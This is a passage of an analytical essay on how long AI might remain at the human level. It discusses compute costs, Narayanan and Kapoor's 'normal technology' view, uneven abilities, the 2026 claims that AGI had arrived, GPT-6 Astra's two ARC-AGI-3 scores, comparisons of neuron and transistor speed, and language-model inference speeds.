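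All of these figures are for work of a fixed quality. Developers can also use cheaper computing to improve the best AI, so AI may not stay at the human level for long even if it is too expensive to replace many workers. If the Go-based estimate of 30 to 300 times as much computing, from the commenter on Byrnes's essay, held for AGI, a developer on a constant budget would wait 1.3 to 2.2 years at the 13-fold rate, or 2.5 to 4.1 years at the fourfold rate. A bigger budget would shorten the wait.

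High cost is therefore a good reason to expect a crossing of a few years, but a poor reason to expect one of decades. The argument would be stronger if each step beyond the human level took far more computing than the last, a possibility that Genewein and colleagues raise.

### AI as a "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer transition. In a 2025 guide to their view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that AI brings benefits and risks when people put it to use, which happens slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They compare it to electricity, so they don't expect its effects to be small.

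They divide the process into four stages. Developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. The last can be the slowest, because it often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI with the internet. Most knowledge work now relies on the internet, but that shift took a few decades and had only small effects on productivity.

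Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are "slippery concepts". They prefer to separate capability, roughly what a system can do, from power, roughly how much it can affect the world. A very capable system might have little power if people and organisations kept control of it.

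Narayanan and Kapoor also think that human limits matter less than most people suppose. A computer can win at chess by sheer calculation, but they believe that few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think that human forecasting has reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that by human ability they mean what people can do with their training and tools, including AI, not the biological brain alone.

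That definition makes superintelligence much harder to reach, because every advance in AI can also raise the human level. An AI could beat every unaided person at every task and still not count as superintelligent if people using AI did at least as well. The prediction about forecasting is easier to test, though it concerns only one kind of work. Their belief that tasks like chess are rare already looks weaker than it did in 2025. Genewein and colleagues list, among AI's recent work, a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time.

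Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues wrote that the automation of AI research had begun, though only barely. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on how close the loop is, because they think even a self-improving AI would run into external obstacles that it couldn't remove by improving its own design.

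They reject a fast takeoff, but they also say that an AI breakthrough shouldn't count against their view, nor a disappointing model in its favor. Their argument is therefore much stronger on how long society would take to change than on how long AI would stay at the human level. AI could go from ordinary human ability to far beyond Einstein's in a year, and most hospitals and courts could still take another thirty years to find a use for it.

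## The case that there is no single human level to pass through

Some writers deny that AI progress follows a single line with a human range somewhere on it, an assumption behind both the arguments for a quick passage through that range and those for a slow one. If machines and people have different mixes of abilities, AI doesn't reach the human level on any particular date, and how long it stays there depends on how we combine many abilities into one measure.

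### Minds that don't line up

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "linear model" for the idea that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They point out that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on it. A graph of exponential growth plots a quantity against time, and if minds have no overall order, intelligence can't be that quantity. Narrower measures, such as the number of working programs an AI can write in a day, could still grow exponentially.

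The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They point to AI's uneven abilities, and think we imagine a machine catching up with us because it talks like us. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) goes further and objects to comparing AI with individual people, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. That is a fair point about intelligence in general, but a company that needs a contract translated can still compare an AI's translation with a person's.

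The roboticist Hans Moravec described human abilities as a landscape and advancing computer performance as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination are mountain peaks. The water covers these places one after another, and the land has no single height for it to reach.

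Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes this passage to support a more radical claim, that people aren't general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, people aren't general if a machine can learn even one task that no person can. His examples include working out a password from the sound of typing and telling from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke. He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. The child would never learn to see as well as other people, although the nerve would still carry all the information.

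It is hard to prove that nobody could learn something, so Yampolskiy suggests estimating how long it would take at human speed. If it would take more than 120 years, a generous lifespan, no person can do it.

Yampolskiy defines AGI as a system that can learn anything learnable, so it is the same as superintelligence. He concludes that the debate about takeoff speed "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". But this only renames the gap, because fifty years could still pass between a machine that matches people at what people do and one that can learn everything else. His examples are more useful than his conclusion, because they show that human abilities cover only part of what minds can do and that quite simple programs can already do things people can't.

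A machine could surpass any one person without ever beating a human expert in the expert's own field. Suppose it matched a good surgeon at diagnosis, a good tax lawyer at tax law, and so on through every profession. Genewein and colleagues would count this as a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and their own very high bar for the term.

### Ten abilities

An example shows how much depends on the way we combine abilities. Suppose AI has ten abilities that all start at 0, and a typical person scores 100 in each. The slowest grows by 10 points a year and the fastest by 40, with the other rates evenly spaced between them.

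| What counts as reaching the human level | Year | Slowest ability | Fastest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability at 100 | 2.5 | 25 | 100 |
| Average at 100 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Six of ten at 100 | 4.3 | 43 | 171 |
| Eight of ten at 100 | 6 | 60 | 240 |
| All ten at 100 | 10 | 100 | 400 |

Under the strictest rule, the first AGI is above people in nine abilities out of ten and has at least twice the human score in seven. This fits what Genewein and colleagues expect of the first AGI. Their own looser rule, which covers only most tasks, also fits, but the system is then less impressive. In year 4.3 it is above the human level in five abilities, with a top score of 171, and below it in four.

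The length of takeoff also depends on the measure. If superintelligence means 200 points, the average takes four years to rise from 100 to 200, from year 4 to year 8, while the slowest ability takes ten, from year 10 to year 20. Someone who judged AGI by the slowest ability and superintelligence by the average would find that superintelligence came two years before AGI. Noah Smith's claim that superintelligence is already here, although people are still better at some things, is a bit like this.

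Averages also depend on which abilities are listed. Splitting calculation into five abilities would raise the average without changing the machine. And it isn't clear what it would mean to be four times as good as a person at conversation. Counting how many abilities have reached 100 avoids the problem of interpreting such multiples, because it only requires knowing whether each ability has reached the human level.

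*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids it too. The paper compares AI with a well-educated adult, a higher bar than a typical person, on ten broad abilities. Each ability counts for at most 10% of the total, so excelling at one can't make up for weakness in another. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. In the example, a score capped this way would be 83% in year 4, when the plain average has already reached 100.

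*Four Phases of AGI*, an essay written for policymakers, accepts that abilities advance at different rates but keeps a human-level phase, as a band with blurry edges. It suggests that the band could be narrow, like visible light within the electromagnetic spectrum, and might run from 2025 to 2028, with superintelligence from about 2035. Whether such a band is useful depends on how far apart the abilities are. If the ten rates ran from 24 to 26 points a year, every ability would reach 100 within four months of the others, and talking about "the" human level would do little harm. If the rates ran from 10 to 40, the first and last abilities would reach 100 seven and a half years apart.

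### The announcements of 2026

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI already exists. As Johnson explains in an article for the university, they require an AGI to have breadth across many fields and depth within them, but not perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either. Nor do they require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

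They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. They think the best language models have passed the lower two tiers, and that critics who demand the third are confusing AGI with superintelligence.

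This is a good argument against holding machines to a standard that people fail, but it is weaker on what the machines lack. Genewein and colleagues use almost the same threshold for AGI and still don't count current models as meeting it. So people who agree on a definition can still disagree about which tasks to count.

The dispute intensified in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 3 September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, which requires more than matching a typical person.

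Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said people at OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it had become "this blurry thing". He thought the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. That is close to saying that there is no single level.

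Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but didn't mention this test in September. Nobody had yet seen an AI build such a company alone. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

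The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's conversation test to Steve Wozniak's, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society, which represents researchers in the field, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI in these statements, and that no test is generally accepted. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on operating a computer and 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench. These scores suggest that Astra's abilities are uneven, but they can't show where the human level is, because a typical adult would score about zero on the mathematics.

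The society also warns against combining the abilities of different systems as if one system had them all. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. People also combine abilities in this way when they compare "AI" with "humans", as if one person could both win at chess and perform surgery.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and said that success in eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these sound more like superintelligence. That seems right about the screenplay, which very few adults could write, but the video game is a fairer test of what an ordinary person can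 do.

Other critics pointed to more ordinary failures. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI. He had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old playlists from one music service to another, and had to supervise it for three hours. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that two researchers who had worked on AGI long before the current boom were also unconvinced. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel found that Astra did only things he could do himself, though it did them faster.

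In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were already general when they were barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived years ago, and the September argument was about how good a general system has to be.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

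The most widely repeated evidence for AGI was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives two results, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The model was the same both times, but the harness was different. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information the model keeps from one step to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations to save space. Similarly, a chess player who forgot the reason for each move after making it, and had only their notes to rely on, would play much better with an ordinary memory.

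Extra reasoning didn't make up for using the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% there at maximum reasoning effort, but 96.7% with effort set to "none" in the harness that preserved its reasoning state. Other models benefited too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia.

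The model itself had also improved a lot. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is the fair comparison, but many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness, as TNW points out. Earlier models had done even worse than Sol, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Which score matters depends on the question. The standard harness treats all models alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The higher score is a better guide to what people can do with Astra, since any developer can switch on the same settings. It also seems a fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves.

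With the better memory, Astra also learned efficiently. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median for people who finished the level, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. However, ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

Progress elsewhere was uneven. TNW cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra only equalled its predecessor overall. It was better at long office tasks and made up fewer facts, but it was worse at banking support and scientific programming. Abilities can therefore fall from one model to the next, which the ten-ability example doesn't allow for.

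### When one weak ability matters

For some purposes, nobody needs to know whether AI has reached the human level overall. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach a "critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Such a system could steal a hospital's records even if it couldn't write a good screenplay.

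Strengths can also make up for weaknesses. Early chess programs beat grandmasters who judged positions better, because the programs could search through far more moves. Go programs later beat the best professionals despite having blind spots that a good amateur could exploit. In both games, machines started winning before they matched every part of a champion's skill, so anyone waiting for a full match would have missed the change.

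But in many jobs, strengths can't make up for a missing ability. The Week reports that Bostrom compares using today's AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit who is always on "their first day at the job". Such a recruit could draft a superb legal argument but couldn't run a two-year case, because they would forget overnight what the client wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise found that long-term memory was an especially serious weakness in current models.

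The ten-ability example shows how many jobs one such weakness might delay. Suppose there is one job for every possible set of three abilities, which makes 120 jobs, and AI can do a job only when all three have reached 100. In year 4, when the average reaches the human level, AI can do 10 of them. By the middle of year 8, nine abilities have reached 100 and AI can do 84. The other 36 all need the slowest ability, so AI can't do any of them until year 10, when it can do them all. If each job needed five abilities instead of three, the slowest would delay half of all jobs.

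So a common threshold can still matter even if abilities don't lie on a single scale. When the last ability reaches the required level in year 10, the others are between 133 and 400. In those 36 jobs, AI would go from useless to far better than the person it replaced, with no ordinary stage in between, even though every ability had grown steadily.

Real jobs are more flexible than this. A person can supply the missing ability while AI does the rest, and Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks that companies try hard to remove. Developers can work around a weakness without fixing it. Brockman told Stratechery that models had got much further than he expected just by writing things down, and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a better memory can add. A lawyer's assistant with good notes might manage a case for months. It is harder to say whether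 notes could replace the judgement people build up over years in a job.

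## How neurons compare with transistors

Whatever its mix of abilities, the first AGI will run on electronic parts that work far faster than nerve cells. Some arguments for a quick passage through the human-level stage skip many steps between the speed of the parts and the speed of the mind.

### Firings and clock cycles

A neuron receives signals from thousands of other neurons through contacts called synapses. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires, sending a pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second down its output fibre, the axon. The pulse releases chemicals at synapses on other neurons. The neuron then needs a moment to recover before it can fire again.

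A processor keeps time with a clock, an electrical signal that alternates regularly between two levels. In each clock cycle, the circuits take in values, and their transistors (tiny electronic switches) turn on and off to produce a result for the next cycle. One cycle may be enough to add two numbers. A 2 GHz processor runs two billion cycles a second, so each one takes half a nanosecond.

Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 firings a second, in the part of his 2014 book that AI Impacts reproduces. By that measure, a 2 GHz processor is ten million times faster. His figures for the speed of signals, at most 120 metres a second in an axon and 300 million between processors that communicate by light, give a ratio of 2.5 million. (Signals in real computers usually travel at more like 200 million metres a second.)

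Bostrom uses the second ratio to compare how large a brain and an electronic mind could be. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, a brain could be at most 60 centimetres across, while an electronic mind could be about the size of a dwarf planet.

The factor of ten million depends on which neurons we count and whether we use their peak or average firing rate. Most neurons fire far below their peak rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that neurons in the mammalian cortex fire only a few times a second on average. Compared with a neuron firing four times a second, the processor would be 500 million times faster.

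However, the exact timing of a firing can matter as much as the number of firings. Zheng and Meister mention that a single optic nerve fibre can signal an event with a precision of one millisecond. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that human cortical neurons can follow inputs that vary up to 400 to 600 times a second, although this doesn't mean that they fire that often. If a copy of a brain had to update every neuron once a millisecond, the ratio would fall to two million.

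All these ratios are enormous, but they compare different amounts of work. A neuron combines thousands of inputs before it fires, while a processor might only add two numbers in a cycle.

### The 10,000-fold calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares try to allow for this difference in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They take 100 firings a second as the fastest rate for a neuron, which is half Bostrom's figure, and a billion switchings a second for a transistor. A transistor can therefore switch ten million times between one firing and the next. They suppose that a computer needs 1,000 switchings, one after another, to do the work of a single firing, so a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

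They regard 1,000 as generous. They imagine a pulse whose strength changes in 999 interactions along its route. Each interaction depends on the one before, so the computer has to work through them in order. Representing the pulse's strength at any moment might take hundreds of transistors, but these work in parallel and add no time.

They also describe a much cruder device, in which each neuron is simply on or off and fixed circuits determine which neurons turn on next. It would run at transistor speed. They think it would probably leave out too much to do what a brain does, and it couldn't learn, because its rules would be part of the wiring.

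Yudkowsky and Soares offer the 10,000-fold speed-up as a lower bound on what is physically possible. They say they aren't predicting how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take, and the calculation doesn't forecast how fast the first AGI will think. It covers only the pulse and leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for that computation, but would be surprised if it took well over a thousand switchings in series. If it took another thousand, the speed-up would halve to 5,000.

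The speed-up is easy to recalculate with other assumptions. It equals a billion divided by the product of the brain's steps per second and the number of transistor switchings in series that each step requires.

| Switchings in series per step | 100 steps a second | 200 steps a second | 1,000 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
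| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The machine keeps some advantage under most of these assumptions. The advantage disappears only if each step takes at least a million consecutive switchings and the brain takes 1,000 steps a second.

### How much one neuron does

In the simplest textbook model, a neuron adds up its recent inputs and fires when the total is high enough. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) examined how far a more realistic neuron departs from this model. They started with a detailed computer simulation of a cell from a rat's cortex, including its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive inputs. They then fed the simulated cell random signals and trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire.

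A network with a single hidden unit matched the textbook neuron almost perfectly. For the rat cell, the researchers tried many designs before finding one that worked, with seven layers of 128 units each. The final version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose response to a signal depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

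Human neurons seem to be even more complex. Shapira and colleagues report that networks of various depths were worse at imitating a simulated human neuron than a simulated rat neuron. They also describe a human dendrite that responds to either of two inputs but not to both together, which no single unit that simply adds its inputs can do.

ELSC, the brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, translates the rat result into around 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons. Most of those units work at the same time, so their number weakens the 10,000-fold calculation less than it might seem to. Serial speed depends on the number of layers, because each layer has to wait for the one before. Within a layer, each unit must add up many inputs, but circuits can add numbers in pairs, so a thousand numbers take only ten rounds.

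Suppose, as a rough guess, that each layer takes 150 switchings in series. Seven layers then take about 1,000, the number Yudkowsky and Soares assumed for a whole firing. But the network has to make a new prediction every millisecond, so the last column of the table applies, and the machine is about 1,000 times faster than a person.

A machine may not need to copy neurons this closely. ELSC leaves it to future work to find out how much of this capacity the brain uses. It would also take many neurons to imitate a circuit that multiplies two ten-digit numbers, but this wouldn't show that the circuit is more intelligent than a neuron. Even the seven-layer network was a big simplification, since it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it copied.

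In his 1998 paper, Bostrom thought simple standard parts could probably replace neurons in a simulation. He also thought people could replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that takes less computing than simulating each one, once they understood the brain well enough. But he said nobody yet knew how much detail a simulation had to keep, and the work on single neurons hasn't settled this.

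### A hundred steps

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made an argument that favours fast hardware. If a neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, someone who recognises a face in half a second can't have taken more than about a hundred steps in a row, however many neurons took part in each. Bostrom, who sets a similar limit, thinks the number might be only a few dozen.

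Kirchner and Thorpe found that people asked to tell pictures of animals from other pictures began to move their eyes in response after only 120 milliseconds. *A high-capacity model for one shot association learning in the brain* concludes that each brain region on the way has just 10 to 20 milliseconds to process the signal and pass it on. That leaves time for six to twelve regions in sequence, with each neuron firing once or very few times.

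If a judgement takes so few steps, a machine using the same method would have very little to do in sequence. At 1,000 switchings per step, a hundred steps would take it 100,000 switchings, or a tenth of a millisecond, while the person took 5,000 times as long. A chess player who considers a move for ten minutes has time for 120,000 steps, which the machine could complete in about an eighth of a second.

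This argument assumes that an AI would use the same method as the brain, but nobody knows how to write down the brain's hundred steps for recognising a face, let alone the 120,000 for choosing a chess move. An AI might reach the same answer by a method with a thousand times as many steps, which would cut its speed advantage from 5,000-fold to fivefold. Brains show that a short method exists, but AI developers may not find one.

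A machine could also take many more steps than a brain and still finish sooner. Bostrom points out that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to divide into parts that run in parallel. Suppose a calculation has a million stages, each of which needs the result of the one before. At 5 milliseconds a stage, a brain would need nearly an hour and a half, even if it never lost its place. A processor that needed a thousand switching operations per stage would finish in a second.

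### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measure human speed by how much information people's actions convey, in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their estimates come from a review of studies spanning most of the past century.

Typing illustrates how to estimate the rate at which a person produces information. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second if a word has five. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

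Other activities give similar results:

- A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds first. There are about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second.
- A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. The number of possible orders is about 2^226, which makes nearly 18 bits a second.
- Another memory champion learned 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, at just under 5 bits a second.

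Some activities are faster than typing. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. These rates are all far below the 1.6 billion bits a second or so that they estimate the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at roughly two bits a firing, carries about as much information per second as the typist produces.

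Neuroscientists disagree about what the estimate leaves out. The New York Times (2024) quotes Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University, who says the rate would be "vastly higher" if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. But he finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle also accepts that there is a bottleneck and places it below 50 bits a second. His article is on the website of Paradromics, which makes brain implants and would benefit if people could exchange information with computers faster.

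Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that the low figure is less strange than it looks, because it counts only the choices that change the outcome. Someone who turns one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, but must also position their fingers, adjust their grip and correct the movement by touch. Similarly, a few words can convey a lot to a friend who already knows the background. Jiang also leaves open whether the brain has a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in behaviour, since all existing measurements come from what people do.

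The estimate is a good guide to how quickly people can take in information and act on it, but it doesn't count the steps they go through in between, which matter if we want to know how fast people think. For example, a chess grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 possible moves conveys about 5 bits. That is less than a hundredth of a bit per second, a thousand times slower than a typist by this measure.

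People may find it hard to keep up with fast machines by connecting their brains to computers. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to get around the slowness of fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get around the limit, and that nobody really knows why it exists.

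Part of the explanation seems to be that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one, although considering them all at once would be a big advantage. A computer could follow a thousand lines of play at once, each no faster than a person would, and its lead would come mostly from throughput rather than clock rate.

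### What it would take to run a brain faster

The brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons working in parallel, which gives it enormous throughput on about 20 watts. A single fast circuit can't match that throughput, so a machine that used the brain's methods would need a huge number of circuits, and the faster it ran, the more it would need.

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom estimated the brain's throughput by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value might be much lower. Moravec had compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges in images, and his method gave 10^14 for the whole brain, a thousand times less.

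A brain running 10,000 times faster would need 10,000 times as many operations a second. Large AI chips today perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on one kilowatt.

| Estimate of the brain's throughput | Power at human speed | Chips at 10,000 times human speed | Power at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 operations a second | 100 watts | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 10^17 operations a second | 100 kilowatts | 1 million | 1 gigawatt |

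On the lower estimate, a large company could easily afford to run one fast mind. On the higher estimate, that mind would use about as much electricity as a big power station produces. The owner could instead use the same million chips to run 10,000 minds at human speed, which might be just as good for work that divides easily.

If a step that takes a neuron 5 milliseconds has to take half a microsecond, a signal moving at 200 million metres a second can travel only 100 metres during the step. A thousand chips fit easily within that distance, but a million would need a much larger site. Signals between its far ends would arrive too late, unless the designers placed the parts that communicate the most near each other.

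Physics seems to allow computation that is far more energy-efficient than neurons. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements by Laughlin and colleagues in blowflies, whose visual neurons use about 5 × 10^−14 joules to process one bit. The theoretical minimum for erasing a bit at body temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, some 17 million times less. When the article appeared in 2015, computers used far more energy per bit than neurons, but nothing in principle prevents them from becoming more efficient than neurons.

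There is a good case that a machine could think as well as a person and thousands of times faster. Brains show that thinking can be done in few enough consecutive steps, and transistors are fast enough to run such a method at that speed. But the first AGI won't necessarily use such a method, and its owners may not be able to afford enough hardware to run it that fast. The AI researcher Ege Erdil objects to arguing from clock speeds for similar reasons. Even if every transistor were ten million times faster than a neuron, a program that needed ten million consecutive switchings for each step of a brain working at 100 steps a second would think no faster than a person.

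## How fast AI systems think in practice

A fast processor completes about ten million clock cycles between two firings of a fast neuron, but a large language model can need more cycles than that to write one word. Erdil (2024) explains why in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, based on the chips available at the time.

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. To produce a token, a model runs its input through all its layers in order, which is called a forward pass. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies the previous layer's output by the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Each forward pass must finish before the next can start, because every token depends on the ones before it.

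Erdil's example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which runs at about 1.4 billion cycles a second. Access to the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles, and access to the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other delays, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication at all, and about 100 microseconds for one that makes good use of its circuits. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must follow one another:

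100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

The processor completes about 28 million clock cycles in the 20 milliseconds it takes to generate one token. In that time, a neuron at Bostrom's peak rate of 200 firings a second would fire four times.

The 100-microsecond figure depends on cost as well as physics. If every multiplication took only 4.5 microseconds, the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. But only small multiplications are that quick, so the owner of a large model would have to divide the work among many chips, which would then have to wait for one another.

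The limit of 50 tokens a second applies to serial speed. Throughput can be much higher, because the chip can work on many people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds. With 200 requests at once, it produces 10,000 tokens a second, but each person still gets 50.

Erdil thinks throughput is the better measure of AI's abilities. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100 chip. A forward pass of a leading model in 2024 probably took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so a computer with the brain's throughput could in principle produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that the models of 2024 didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

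Several readers disagreed. One calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a programmer writes. Erdil replied that this ignores quality. GPT-4 produced tokens more slowly than GPT-3.5 but finished hard tasks sooner, and if only output speed mattered, a pocket calculator would think faster than either. This is a good objection to counting tokens, but the same reader pointed out that counting operations is also flawed, because a machine might reach the brain's results with far fewer of them. Comparing how long people and machines take on tasks that both can do seems fairer.

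### Keeping the weights close

Ordinary AI services are still about as fast as Erdil calculated. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that some customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable public model, at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI described this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

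Cerebras (2026), which makes the chips for Ultrafast mode, says that the mode uses the same model weights at the same precision, and that only the hardware is different. AI usually runs on GPUs, chips first designed for graphics. A GPU keeps most of a model's weights in separate memory chips and has to read them again for each forward pass. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of later work by Erdil, calculates that an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read everything in its memory once. If the weights filled that memory, the model couldn't do more than 42 passes a second, however fast the arithmetic was.

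Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate, each from a whole silicon wafer. One chip has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its 900,000 processing cores, and the cores can read all of it in about two microseconds. Sol is too big for one wafer, so Cerebras splits its layers across several. The weights stay in place, and only the results of each group of layers move to the next wafer.

In May, Cerebras used about 20 of its systems to run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured its speed at 981 tokens a second, 23 times the median for GPU-based services. Kimi uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, selected from groups called experts. Cerebras keeps all the experts for a layer on the same wafer, so the selection doesn't cause delays between wafers.

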